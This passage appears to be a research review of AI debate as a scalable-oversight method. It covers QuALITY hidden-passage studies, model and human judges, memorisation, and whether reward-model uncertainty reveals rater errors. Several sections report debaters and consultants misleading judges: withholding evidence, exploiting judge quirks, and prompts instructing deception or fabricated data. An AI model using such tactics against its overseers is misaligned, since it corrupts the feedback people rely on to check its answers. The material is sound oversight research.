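The main reservation about these results is that judges had a reliable way to check quotes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without one, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the study, 81% said they mostly relied on the quotes. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, accuracy fell when the experts could argue but not quote. It was highest when they could only quote, so the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer.

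The researchers expect that useful versions of debate will also depend on evidence that someone can check. Debaters might quote trusted sources, run simulations for a mathematical question, or cite experimental data in physics. The researchers concede that stronger models may know things they cannot cite, and that a scientific literature is much larger than a short story.

Quotes were checked in every session, which guards against invented evidence, but most of the observed errors occurred because a consultant withheld a passage or an honest debater failed to find it. A reward model trained on these judges' choices would also learn to rely on the green highlighting that marks verified quotes. That is sensible here, but it would not help in a setting without a quote checker, where the model's uncertainty might be quite different.

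### Access to the individual judgments

The paper links to a GitHub repository, ucl-dark/llm_debate, for its code. UCL DARK Lab, the University College London group that hosts the repository, describes it only as a code release, but when the researchers announced the paper, they said they were also releasing the 6,476 human judgments there as a dataset. They also set up a website for reading the debates. Wen and colleagues took 8,525 judgments from this project, which is more than the number of human judgments in the paper, so their training set must differ in some way. They may have included judgments by models or used some human judgments more than once.

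Before planning a study, a researcher should check that the files link each pick to its transcript, the judge's identity and confidence, and the side the consultant defended. The test within confidence bands needs the first three, and the comparison of honest and dishonest consultants needs all four. The explanations would help remove accidental clicks.

The 6,476 judgments include 480 from people who saw no transcript, and they appear to include the training and selection rounds as well. The most suitable are the 953 from the test phase and the 2,362 from seven earlier experiments, in which the researchers tried different models, prompts and word limits. If judges erred as often in the earlier experiments as in the test phase, the combined 3,315 judgments contain about 560 errors.

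They are also already split for training and testing, since none of the 47 test questions shares a story with the 144 questions used in the earlier experiments. A researcher could train a reward model on the earlier picks and measure its uncertainty on the 161 test-phase errors, which involve stories absent from the training data. But 2,362 picks are few for training, and the earlier experiments included weaker consultants, so the most persuasive ones would appear only in the test data.

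## Language models as the blinded judge

Khan and colleagues needed over a thousand hours of annotators' time to collect their human judgments, and only a few thousand of those judgments are suitable for training a reward model. Model judges aren't limited by annotators' time. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael had a language model judge about 10,000 transcripts for each round of debater training.

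A model judge also gives a probability with every pick. Before it answers "A" or "B", it computes a score for each letter, called a logit, and the gap between the two logits sets the probability of each answer. The same formula turns a reward model's scores into predicted picks. If experimenters sampled the answer a hundred times, the share of A's would be close to the model's probability for A. To get a hundred answers from people, they would need a hundred judges for one transcript. They can also show the model the same transcript again with the answers in reverse order, whereas a person would recognize the transcript.

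None of this helps if the model can answer without the transcript, because then the passage isn't really hidden from it.

### A judge that scored 67% without any arguments

In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan used versions of Claude 2 as both debaters and judge. He cut each QuALITY question to two answer options, trained on 1,586 questions and kept 500 for validation. One model wrote an argument for each answer, and the judge read both. The argument for A received a reward equal to the judge's logit for A minus its logit for B, and the argument for B received the negative of that reward.

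If the judge gives A an 88% probability, the argument for A earns about +2 and the argument for B about −2. Moving a judge from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the reward, while moving one from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. A debater with the wrong answer thus has a strong incentive to keep pushing a judge it has already misled, which produces confident errors. Arnesen and colleagues later compared rewards based on the logit, the log probability, and the plain probability. Debaters trained on the plain probability narrowly beat the others.

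Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debater, using the answer key. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on the validation questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. For comparison, he trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without showing it any arguments. It memorized the training answers, but its accuracy on new questions did not improve (67.2% before training and 67.0% after).

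The arguments therefore added only 6 points of accuracy at the start and 11 at the end. A judge that could answer a third of the questions without the debate and guessed the rest would also score 67%, so many of this judge's correct picks may not have depended on the debate.

Training on the answer key also makes the judge a poor stand-in for a fallible rater. In early experiments, before Radhakrishnan trained the judge, the debater found a phrasing that the judge favored. It opened its case for the wrong answer by conceding that the right one might seem correct at first glance. This stopped being a problem once the judge was trained on the key. Raters without a key might have kept falling for it, and a reward model trained on their picks would have learned to treat the phrasing as a sign of a good answer.

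The untrained judge is more useful for studying rater error because, at 73.1% accuracy, it gets about 135 of the 500 validation questions wrong. To produce more errors, an experimenter could have a skilled debater argue for the wrong answer and a weak one for the right answer, since Radhakrishnan found that judges' accuracy depended heavily on the difference in the debaters' skill. The published update includes only three transcripts, so another team would have to generate its own debates.

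### Why another blind judge scored only 48%

Khan and colleagues also tested a model judge that saw only the question and two options, partly to check whether the model had seen the dataset in training. It got 48% right, slightly worse than guessing.

This figure seems to rest on 47 questions, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The margin for Radhakrishnan's 500 questions is about 4 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as 19 points, but it could account for a good part of the gap. The 60% that people scored without a transcript came from a different set of 24 questions, so it isn't good evidence that people guess better than models.

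The choice of questions probably explains much of the rest. Radhakrishnan's two sets total 2,086 questions, the same number as QuALITY's development set, so he probably used all of it. In that case, about half of his questions were not in QuALITY-HARD, and a quarter were not about Gutenberg stories. Khan and colleagues used only HARD questions on Gutenberg stories. They also kept only questions where the question writer's own answer matched the key and validators' ratings suggested that a reader would usually need more than a sentence or two of the text.

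Easier questions are also easier to guess. Pang and colleagues trained a DeBERTa model without the text, and its scores imply about 48% accuracy on the questions that were not HARD, ten points more than on the HARD ones. Non-fiction can also be easier to guess, because a model may know the subject. One of Radhakrishnan's printed questions, based on a 1990s article, asks for the most "foolproof" way for a president to carry on an affair. One option describes in detail a scheme using an aide's adjoining hotel room, and the other is to get his wife's permission. The detailed scheme is correct, and a reader who had never seen the article might well guess that.

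Because of position bias, the model judge's score in the study by Khan and colleagues may understate how many questions it could have answered. When every question appears in both orders, a judge that always chooses the first option would score 50%, regardless of what it knew about the story.

These explanations account for most of the gap without any memory of the stories, but they don't rule memory out. An experimenter could test for memory by renaming the characters in the questions and options. This would preserve clues in the wording but make a remembered plot harder to use, so if blind accuracy fell, memory would be the likely reason.

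### What models remember of old science fiction

Language models remember famous books best. In *NovelQA* (2024), GPT-4 answered 60.94% of multiple-choice questions about well-known novels correctly without being given the text. *OWL* (2025) reports high recall for titles such as *Alice in Wonderland* and almost none for less prominent works, and *Speak, Memory* (2023) links memorization to a book's popularity on the web. Pang and colleagues note that an earlier dataset mostly used famous sources, which people discuss widely in the texts that models learn from. QuALITY's Gutenberg stories mostly date from the 1950s to the 1970s, and few are famous.

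A model can also memorize a text and still fail to answer questions about it. In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021), a small language model called BART learned to recite a set of passages with 87.3% accuracy but correctly answered only 30% of the questions about them.

The same may not be true of a current model. *NanoKnow* (2026) compared small open models of different sizes and found that larger ones answered more questions without a passage. Models of every size did better on questions that their training data supported. Claude 2 and GPT-4-Turbo date from 2023, so the 67% and 48% figures are not a reliable guide to newer models. Newer models may also have seen the answers, because Pang and colleagues published them with the questions for the training and development sets.

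A developer should therefore measure blind accuracy separately for every model in the experiment. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) defines "context gain" as a model's score with the passage minus its score without it. If the gain is small, a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the passage. In the study by Khan and colleagues, a model judge scored 92.5% with the story and 48% without it, a gain of 44.5 points.

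If the gain is small, the experimenter needs texts the model can't have seen. Pang and colleagues spent $9.10 per question, including the questions they later discarded. At that rate, a thousand questions about stories written after the model's training cut-off would cost about $9,100, plus the cost of the stories. Editing existing stories so that a different answer becomes correct might be cheaper. A model that relied on memory would give the old answer, but new validators would have to check the edited questions.

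### Memory in the judge and in the reward model

Another of Radhakrishnan's transcripts shows how memory could change a judge's pick. The question is where Dan takes Blote, who wants to acquire a time machine. The argument for a time-machine factory has verified quotes, including a phone-book entry for "Time, Incorporated". The argument for a prison, the correct answer, quotes Dan saying "This is where they do time", but the strict quote checker marked it as unverified. A judge that trusts only verified quotes, as instructed, has good reason to choose the factory, while one that remembers the story could recognize Dan's line and choose the prison.

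A judge that has memorized some of the stories would spoil a test of reward-model uncertainty. Suppose it has memorized the stories behind 30 of 100 questions and gets all 30 right, while on the other 70 it relies on the arguments and gets 49 right. All 21 errors are then on stories it hasn't memorized. A reward model built on the same base model has memorized the same stories and may be more certain about them. If its uncertainty is low on those 30 questions and equally high on the other 70, its AUROC for detecting the judge's errors is 0.69, even though its uncertainty cannot distinguish misled picks from correct ones on the 70 questions where the judge needed the arguments.

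A reward model may retain knowledge of the stories that the judge lacks. Reward models usually start from language models that contain information their raters lack, and researchers want to find out whether this information makes a reward model less confident in wrong labels. If the judges are people who have never read the stories, their labels contain none of this knowledge. A reward model that retains the plot then resembles one given the passage, except that nobody knows how much it retains. An experimenter should compare it with a version that is given the passage, and with one built on a base model that shows no knowledge of the stories.

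The exception is memory of the answer key. If the base model saw QuALITY's marked answers in training, the reward model's doubt about wrong labels could come from remembering them. In that case, the doubt wouldn't carry over to real oversight on questions that nobody can answer, because those have no key to memorize.

Dropping every question that the blind judge gets right would bias the test. With two options, the remaining questions would be those where the wording or a false memory points to the wrong answer. It would be better to keep the questions on which the blind judge is near 50/50 in both orders of the options. Alternatively, the analyst could keep every question and use both the blind probability and the judge's stated confidence to predict the judge's errors.

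### A judge fine-tuned on human verdicts

Probabilities from an off-the-shelf model can also be misleading. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident in every format, whereas their human judges tended to be underconfident in debates. Swapping the order of the two answers sometimes reversed GPT-4-Turbo's pick while leaving it more than 98% confident. Averaging the probabilities from both orders would give a value near 50% in these cases, so a developer should do this before using the probabilities as labels.

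Arnesen and colleagues found the same overconfidence in GPT-4-Turbo, which agreed with consultants 72% of the time even though only half of them were defending the right answer. They fine-tuned it on 851 debate and 760 consultancy transcripts from the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. The labels were the human judges' verdicts and confidence levels. Fine-tuning made the model more accurate and better calibrated, especially when the researchers read its confidence from the token probabilities instead of the percentage it wrote.

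This judge is in effect a reward model trained on the picks of fallible raters, and the debaters were then trained on its probabilities. Arnesen and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of the labels may be wrong. If the human judges erred as often as in Khan and colleagues' test phase, the share would be closer to 17%, or about 270 labels. A model that is well calibrated on average could still be equally sure about a transcript that misled its human judge and one that didn't. Repeating the fine-tuning with some human errors and correct verdicts held out, then comparing the model's uncertainty on the two groups, would test this directly.

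Such a study should make one change, which is to show the model the same speeches the judge saw before the verdict. For the consultancies from Khan and colleagues, Arnesen and colleagues gave the model only the consultant's first speech but used the verdict that the human judge reached after the third. Their reason was that extra rounds had not made judges more accurate. But in a study of uncertainty, a verdict that depended on a later quote would be random noise to the model. The model's entropy could then rise because of the missing speeches rather than because anyone had been misled.

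The debaters in these experiments were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the judge. They first imitated human and GPT-4 debaters and then trained on debates against themselves. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points as the debaters improved. Consultants trained in a similar way became more persuasive without making the judge more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues tested 433 HARD questions in four formats. The first two were debate and ordinary consultancy, which they call single consultancy. The third, ensembled consultancy, averages the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer. The fourth, double consultancy, puts both consultants' speeches in one transcript, but neither consultant has seen the other's. They also asked an early version of the debater, which had the story, to pick the answer it wanted to defend. They called a question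 easy if the debater picked the correct answer, which it did 66% of the time.

| Format | All questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Most of debate's advantage over a single consultancy comes from showing the judge both sides. Letting the debaters reply to each other added only about two points, and one-turn debates, which allow no replies, were as accurate as two-turn debates.

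In debates, half of the judge's errors came from the hardest third of the questions. The judge never saw the story, so difficulty most likely affected its errors through the debater, which may argue badly for a correct answer it would not have chosen itself. A reward model that was uncertain on exactly those hard questions would predict the judge's errors with an AUROC of about 0.61. But the answer key was used to separate the hard questions from the rest, and a model that picks the wrong answer may be confident in it.

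The 66% also suggests that a small reward model may not find the right answer even with the whole story in its input. The figure is far below the 92.5% that Khan and colleagues report for a model judge with the full text, although Arnesen and colleagues had trained their model to defend answers, not to choose them. Matching words would not help much either, since Pang and colleagues found that picking the option with the most words in common with the text gives only 26.6% accuracy with four options.

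### Debate strategies that evolve

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, improved the debaters' instructions without changing the models. They began with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Debaters using these prompts argued before a judge that couldn't see the text. In most families, the researchers kept the better half of the prompts in each of 20 generations and had a language model write variations on them.

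One version of the experiment rewarded prompts that won debates, and the other rewarded pairs of prompts that led the judge to the correct answer. Accuracy usually dropped less between the training questions and new ones when prompts were selected for winning, with a gap of up to 13.94 percentage points between the two methods. However, many comparisons used only 3, 5 or 10 questions in each set, so a single unusual question could change the result substantially.

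The questions may also be easier to guess than those of Khan and colleagues. Reedi and colleagues used HARD questions, but for the wrong option they took the one listed after the correct answer instead of the best distractor. They also took the shortest texts first, and in QuALITY these are probably magazine articles about the real world. Anyone reusing the setup should first test how well the judge does without a debate.

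The setup could still help researchers study rater error because the experimenter knows which strategy produced each argument. Some starting prompts tell the debater to lie or invent data. In one run, the deception family had overtaken the logic family by the last two generations. Researchers could use the published code to generate thousands of wrong picks, then compare a reward model's uncertainty after arguments based on honest-sounding logic, false authority and fabrication.

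### Errors that judge and reward model share

Reedi and colleagues used only Qwen 2.5 models, so the judge and debaters came from the same family. For a test of uncertainty, it matters more whether the judge and the reward model share a family. Models from one family tend to learn from similar text and human feedback, so they may share gaps in knowledge, preferences for certain phrasings, and biases about which answers sound right. The reward model could then favour the judge's wrong answer before being trained on any labels.

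Suppose the judge is wrong on 25 of 100 questions, and the reward model's base model would be wrong on 20. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the base model favors the right answer on about 20 of the judge's 25 wrong labels. Training then has to overcome that initial leaning, and the models in an ensemble may disagree because it does so to different degrees in each. If the errors overlap completely, the base model favors the right answer on only 5 of the 25. On the other 20, the wrong label matches the base model's own answer, so there is little reason for the ensemble to disagree.

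Some results suggest that a model's errors persist across repeated attempts. When Khan and colleagues took a majority vote over several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts, errors in debates fell by 19%, and accuracy in consultancies dropped slightly. Combining human judges' votes removed more than half of the errors in debates. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the human votes came from different transcripts, while the model's votes appear to have been on the same one.

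Some evidence also suggests that related models respond to the same arguments. Arnesen and colleagues compared their fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo judge with an untrained GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. Debaters' win rates under the two judges correlated at 0.98. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to exploit quirks of the judge they trained against. However, these correlations compare how often each version of a debater or consultant won, and two judges can agree on that while making mistakes on different questions.

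Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral judge identical transcripts on 400 questions, so the individual verdicts would show how often the judges made the same mistakes. If two judges each erred independently on 25% of the questions, both would be wrong on about 25 of the 400. The real number is probably higher for any pair, because some transcripts would mislead almost any judge. If models from the same developer tend to share errors, the two OpenAI models should have more errors in common with each other than either has with Claude 2.1, although differences in the models' strength would complicate the comparison.

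In the main test, an experimenter could train reward models from two families on the same judge's labels, then repeat this with a judge from the other family. If uncertainty on wrong labels is lower whenever the judge and reward model come from the same family, shared errors are a likely cause. The experimenter should also record each base model's probabilities on the same questions before training. Otherwise, when a reward model is confident in a wrong answer, the experimenter can't tell whether it learned this from the judge's labels or was already as confident before training.

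## Tasks in which the judge sees everything

A blinded judge who picks the wrong answer may have reasoned well from incomplete evidence. Raters in ordinary RLHF often have all the evidence and still err because they can't follow it or already believe something else. A reward model may respond differently to these two kinds of error, so a developer needs to know how similar they are.

### The same judges with and without a hidden article

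Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested model judges on both kinds of task, with 128 questions from each of nine datasets. In QuALITY, BoolQ (yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a modified version of GPQA (very difficult science questions), the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. The hidden text in the modified GPQA was an expert's explanation of the right answer. Five other datasets, including grade-school math, formal logic and the original GPQA, had no text to hide. The ninth dataset had questions with images, which the judge also saw.

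Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides. Four models judged, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. The judges also answered every question without arguments, both with and without the article if there was one. Kenton and colleagues plot the accuracies and test the differences for significance. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone, without the article.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | No article |
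|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Debate no better | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate better | Debate worse |

On tasks with an article, every judge did best when it could read the article. Debate beat consultancy whether or not an article was hidden from the judge. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, consultancy did worst, and debate didn't differ significantly from the judge answering alone (p = 0.11).

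A debate can give a blinded judge facts from the article and help weighing them. Judges who already had all the facts could gain only help weighing them, and they benefited little from it. Most of the errors that debate prevents in hidden-passage experiments are therefore probably due to missing information. Stronger debaters also raised accuracy more in tasks with a hidden article. Kenton and colleagues suggest this may be because judges in those tasks depend on debaters for information.

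The two versions of GPQA could help separate the causes of error because they use the same questions. A researcher could train a separate reward model on the judges' choices in each version, then compare how uncertain the two models are where the judges were wrong. The comparison would be imperfect because the hidden text explains the right answer, so the debater for the wrong answer has to argue against its own source.

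### Errors when no evidence is missing

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that had no hidden text and in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. Twelve came from PrOntoQA, which gives a list of statements, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks what follows from them. In 11 of those 12 debates, the judge made a logical mistake, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

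The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, whose questions are meant to elicit common falsehoods from models. Six of these questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer. In two debates, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. The honest debater argued poorly in two more, the judge made a logical mistake in one, and the last needed outside information.

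In 11 of the 24 debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, the honest side had left out important evidence. In Kenton and colleagues' sample of 24 errors, only 4 are explained by poor arguing from the honest side or a lack of outside information. The comparison is rough, because one study used human judges and the other used a model, but it suggests that hiding the text changes why judges fail as well as how often.

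When the judge sees everything, there is no missing passage to add to the reward model's input, so the model's uncertainty about the judge's labels would depend on how well it reasons and on whether other judges made the same mistake.

### A critic for code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied labels of the kind a developer might use as a training signal. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. In the paper's version of consultancy, the proposer then defends its solution to a weaker model, which judges whether the solution is correct. In its version of debate, a second copy of the stronger model acts as a critic, which decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues for that view, so neither side has to defend an answer it considers wrong. In both formats, the judge sees the problem and the solution.

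The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. Software can check the answers to both, so the researchers know which labels are wrong.

The labels were scored by macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge approves all of them. Its accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 41%, because it never identifies an incorrect solution. Nothing in these labels would train a reward model to be uncertain about any of the 30 incorrect solutions.

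| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked claims (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
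| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The last column covers only cases where the judge reached the right verdict. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checks the critic's claims. With only five pairs, they can't separate these two conditions from general differences in ability.

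Where debate helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. For training, reducing wrong approvals is more valuable than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution teaches a model that flawed work is acceptable.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the study by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, gives an example that suggests why. A program had to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The solution rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1.

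Without a critic, the judge tested the examples supplied with the problem and approved the solution. When there was a critic, it gave the correct minimum and a case in which the program would fail: with three nodes, a sum of 3 passes the program's test even though the minimum is 5. The judge worked out the minimum itself, traced a similar case through the code and rejected the solution. Because the critic had reduced the evaluation of the whole program to one small calculation that the judge could do, a rebuttal could add little. Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might matter more if the debaters were trained on the verdicts.

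A blinded judge can't check a claim in this way and has to wait for someone to quote the story.

A judge that sees everything still has to check it. In another case, a program failed when its input was zero, and the critic correctly said so. The gpt-oss-20B judge had both the code and this objection, but it produced a table of checks that listed a special case for zero, which the code did not have, and rejected the objection with high confidence.

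### Judges who start with a belief

QuALITY judges have few opinions about a story they haven't read. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, deliberately studied judges who already held a relevant belief. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, and anyone who believes such aircraft never existed is likely to choose the false statement. About half the judges started with the correct general belief and half with a false one. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and neither had a text hidden from the judge.

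Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterward (p = 0.028). These percentages are consistent with 38 and 53 of 92 participants being right. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while confidence rose.

After a debate, judges were still confident in many of their wrong answers. Carro and colleagues pooled the debate judgments with those recorded before discussion in their group-discussion condition, and 61.3% were correct. Of the 27.6% made with at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were correct. This cutoff predicts errors with an AUROC of about 0.58, compared with about 0.68 for the 75% cutoff in Khan and colleagues' static debates. The cutoffs and judges differ, but low confidence seems to have been a weaker sign of error in Carro and colleagues' study.

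Model judges gave mixed results. Without an assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. In other runs, the researchers assigned beliefs through the models' instructions. Debate reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% when the belief was false, and raised it from 91% to 93% when the belief was true. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, improving from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief.

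Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. Their model judges had probably learned many of the facts in training, so those without an assigned belief had little to gain from debate. By contrast, the judges in Khan and colleagues' study couldn't have known the answers in advance.

The human results complicate this explanation, because people started out wrong more often than right and still improved. They may have held their beliefs weakly, or the debates may have given them new facts about topics they barely knew. The models' instructions were also to answer from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may have given more weight to the first instruction. Carro and colleagues present the explanation only as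 plausible.

Balancing the beliefs also affects what a reward model would learn. Suppose 90% of judges pick the answer that fits their belief. If half of the judges hold the false belief, their picks split evenly, and the entropy of the reward model's best prediction is 1 bit. If 90% of the judges hold it, as with a common misconception, 82% pick the false answer and the entropy falls to 0.68 bits. The reward model would look more certain in the second case because more of its raters were wrong. A test on balanced data could therefore make false beliefs seem easier to detect than they would be among ordinary raters.

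Carro and colleagues' published data include what each person believed before the debate, so a researcher could separate errors people already held from errors the debate caused. But the study has only 507 human decisions across all conditions, and no domain experts checked the statements, so some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

### Raters who defer to the system

A rater may have no opinion on a question but believe that the AI system knows the answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions were about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

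In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions and could chat with the system, which had given the right answer to three of the four when asked directly. They got 71% right, slightly less than the 75% they would have got by copying those answers. On average, participants moved toward the system's answer, though less far when it was wrong. The average shift would take someone from 50% to 82% confidence in a right answer, and from 50% to 69% in a wrong one. Participants who first read arguments for both options did better on questions the system got wrong, though not overall.

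The second study gave 106 freelancers more time. They read the system's answer to each of 48 questions, then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They got about 74% right, compared with 73% for ten people who did the research without AI help. The freelancers' research made them more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong. Offering some participants a bonus of $15 per correct answer didn't prevent this. Raters who believe a system is usually right can therefore remain wrong even with far more time than QuALITY's hurried readers had.

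Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the chats collected by Bowman and colleagues. On exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the assistant were less likely to answer correctly. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from people answering the questions they knew and deferring to the assistant on the rest. This doesn't explain the gains on QuALITY, which Recchia and colleagues consider a substantially different task.

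Model judges can be even worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. In one of Kenton and colleagues' conditions, the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, which was correct on 84% of the questions that came without an article or image. Judges were equally convinced by right and wrong choices. When an opponent argued back, judges rejected wrong choices much more often but also rejected a few more right ones.

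If every rater defers to a system that is right on 75 of 100 questions, all 100 answers get the same approving label, and nothing in the reward model's training labels marks the 25 wrong ones. Recording raters' probabilities could preserve some of their doubt. With the average shifts in Recchia and colleagues' first study, the labels would be 0.82 for right answers and 0.69 for wrong ones, with entropies of 0.68 and 0.89 bits.

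### The dispute over how narrow the task is

In a forum discussion of Khan and colleagues' paper, a reader objected that the abstract said debate consistently helps people and models answer questions, without making clear that the result came from one dataset and from debaters who knew more than the judge. The reader argued that testing on hidden-passage QuALITY in effect assumes the AI and the judge are equally intelligent and differ only in what they know, which may not be true of future systems. Because debate had reportedly failed on other tasks, the reader thought the paper had found a case where debate works rather than tested it on a typical problem. The reader suggested physics questions with a weaker judge as a more natural test, with the judge answering alone as the baseline.

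Dan Valentine, a co-author of the paper, largely agreed and said the team would add caveats to the abstract. They had spent a few weeks trying debate without hidden information before moving to QuALITY. Debate didn't work with judges weaker than GPT-4. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, the transcript seemed to add noise to answers that were already good, and GPT-4 couldn't argue well about questions it couldn't answer. Valentine didn't consider these failures strong evidence against debate, because the team had done no training and because debates with a weaker judge matter more for oversight than debates in which a model judges itself.

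He also described a test in which GPT-4 judges debates with nothing hidden from it, on tasks where GPT-5 does much better. If the debates didn't improve on GPT-4 answering alone, he would become less optimistic about debate.

Later studies come close to this test but don't settle the question. With no assigned belief, Carro and colleagues' GPT-4o judge went from 86% to 85%, but it already knew most of the answers. The two Gemini models in Elasky and colleagues' study differed much more in ability, and debate improved the judge's labels by 14 points compared with consultancy. These results, along with the mostly small or null effects Kenton and colleagues found, suggest that debate can help without a hidden text, but less reliably than with one.

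Kenton and colleagues also criticize QuALITY itself. They point out that judges relied on verified quotes and that extra rounds didn't improve accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiments. Judges may therefore have gained little from seeing one debater expose flaws in the other's case, which is supposed to be a main advantage of debate.

### Which errors a hidden passage can represent

Hidden-passage datasets contain many cases in which an expert withheld the decisive evidence or quoted a genuine line misleadingly. An AI agent can make the same errors when it reports on its work, for example by leaving out a failed test. A developer who has the full log can give it to the reward model, just as an experimenter can show the rater the story. QuALITY is a reasonable stand-in for studying these errors.

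Hidden-passage experiments are a poor test for false beliefs, because their judges start near 50/50, and for deference, because a judge who always believes a consultant who is wrong half the time is right only 50% of the time. Some judges do reason badly, misreading a debate or overlooking a clear argument. But these are mostly lapses of attention by people who could have understood the evidence, unlike a rater who can't follow a proof.

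If a reward model that has the story is less certain where judges were misled, that would be evidence that it can use information its raters lacked. It might still share its raters' misconceptions, because its base model learned from text by people who held them, and it might miss a flaw in a proof that neither it nor its raters can follow.

A negative result on QuALITY would also be hard to generalize to tasks in which the judge sees everything. Given the transcript, a blinded judge's pick doesn't depend on the story, so training does little to teach the reward model to use it. A judge who can see a program may check it, which makes the pick depend on the code. Suppose 40% of judges find a fault in a program and reject it, while all of them approve a sound program with an equally persuasive defense. The reward model has to use the code to predict these picks, and the entropy of its best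 prediction is 0.97 bits for the faulty program and zero for the sound one. Its uncertainty could therefore reveal an error here even if it didn't on QuALITY. If no judge checks the code, both programs get the same labels and this advantage disappears.

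## What tests of reward-model uncertainty have found so far

Suppose a reward model correctly predicts, with 90% probability, that a judge will choose "cold logic" in the question about "The Avenger", but that answer is wrong about the story. Whether this counts as an error depends on what the experimenter compares the prediction with. Researchers testing reward models' uncertainty have mostly used other raters' choices or a larger reward model's scores, and only occasionally answers known to be correct. Only comparison with correct answers is sure to reveal a mistake that the raters also made.

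### An ensemble that learned from people's choices

Gleave and Irving built their 2022 ensemble from small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model. They copied the model several times and replaced each copy's final layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a reward. They then trained every layer of each copy on people's choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. The copies differed only in the starting values of the final layer and in the random weights given to the training pairs.

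Gleave and Irving first tested their ensemble with active learning, in which a model selects the examples that people should label next. If an ensemble's members disagree most where it has most to learn, labeling the examples they disagree on should improve it faster than labeling random ones. The test allowed up to 4,096 labels, each for a pair of summaries selected from 16 random pairs. Gleave and Irving tried selecting the pair with the greatest disagreement, the pair with the least confident prediction, and the pair containing the summary that a randomly chosen member scored highest. None of these methods was significantly better than picking at random. They suspect that the least confident predictions were often for pairs on which people themselves disagree, where one more label teaches the model little.

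This test counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the people who had compared the summaries. The largest model agreed with them only 65% of the time, even when trained on all the data. Its probabilities were still fairly well calibrated, so the total uncertainty was roughly right, but the ensemble's disagreement did not help in choosing what to label.

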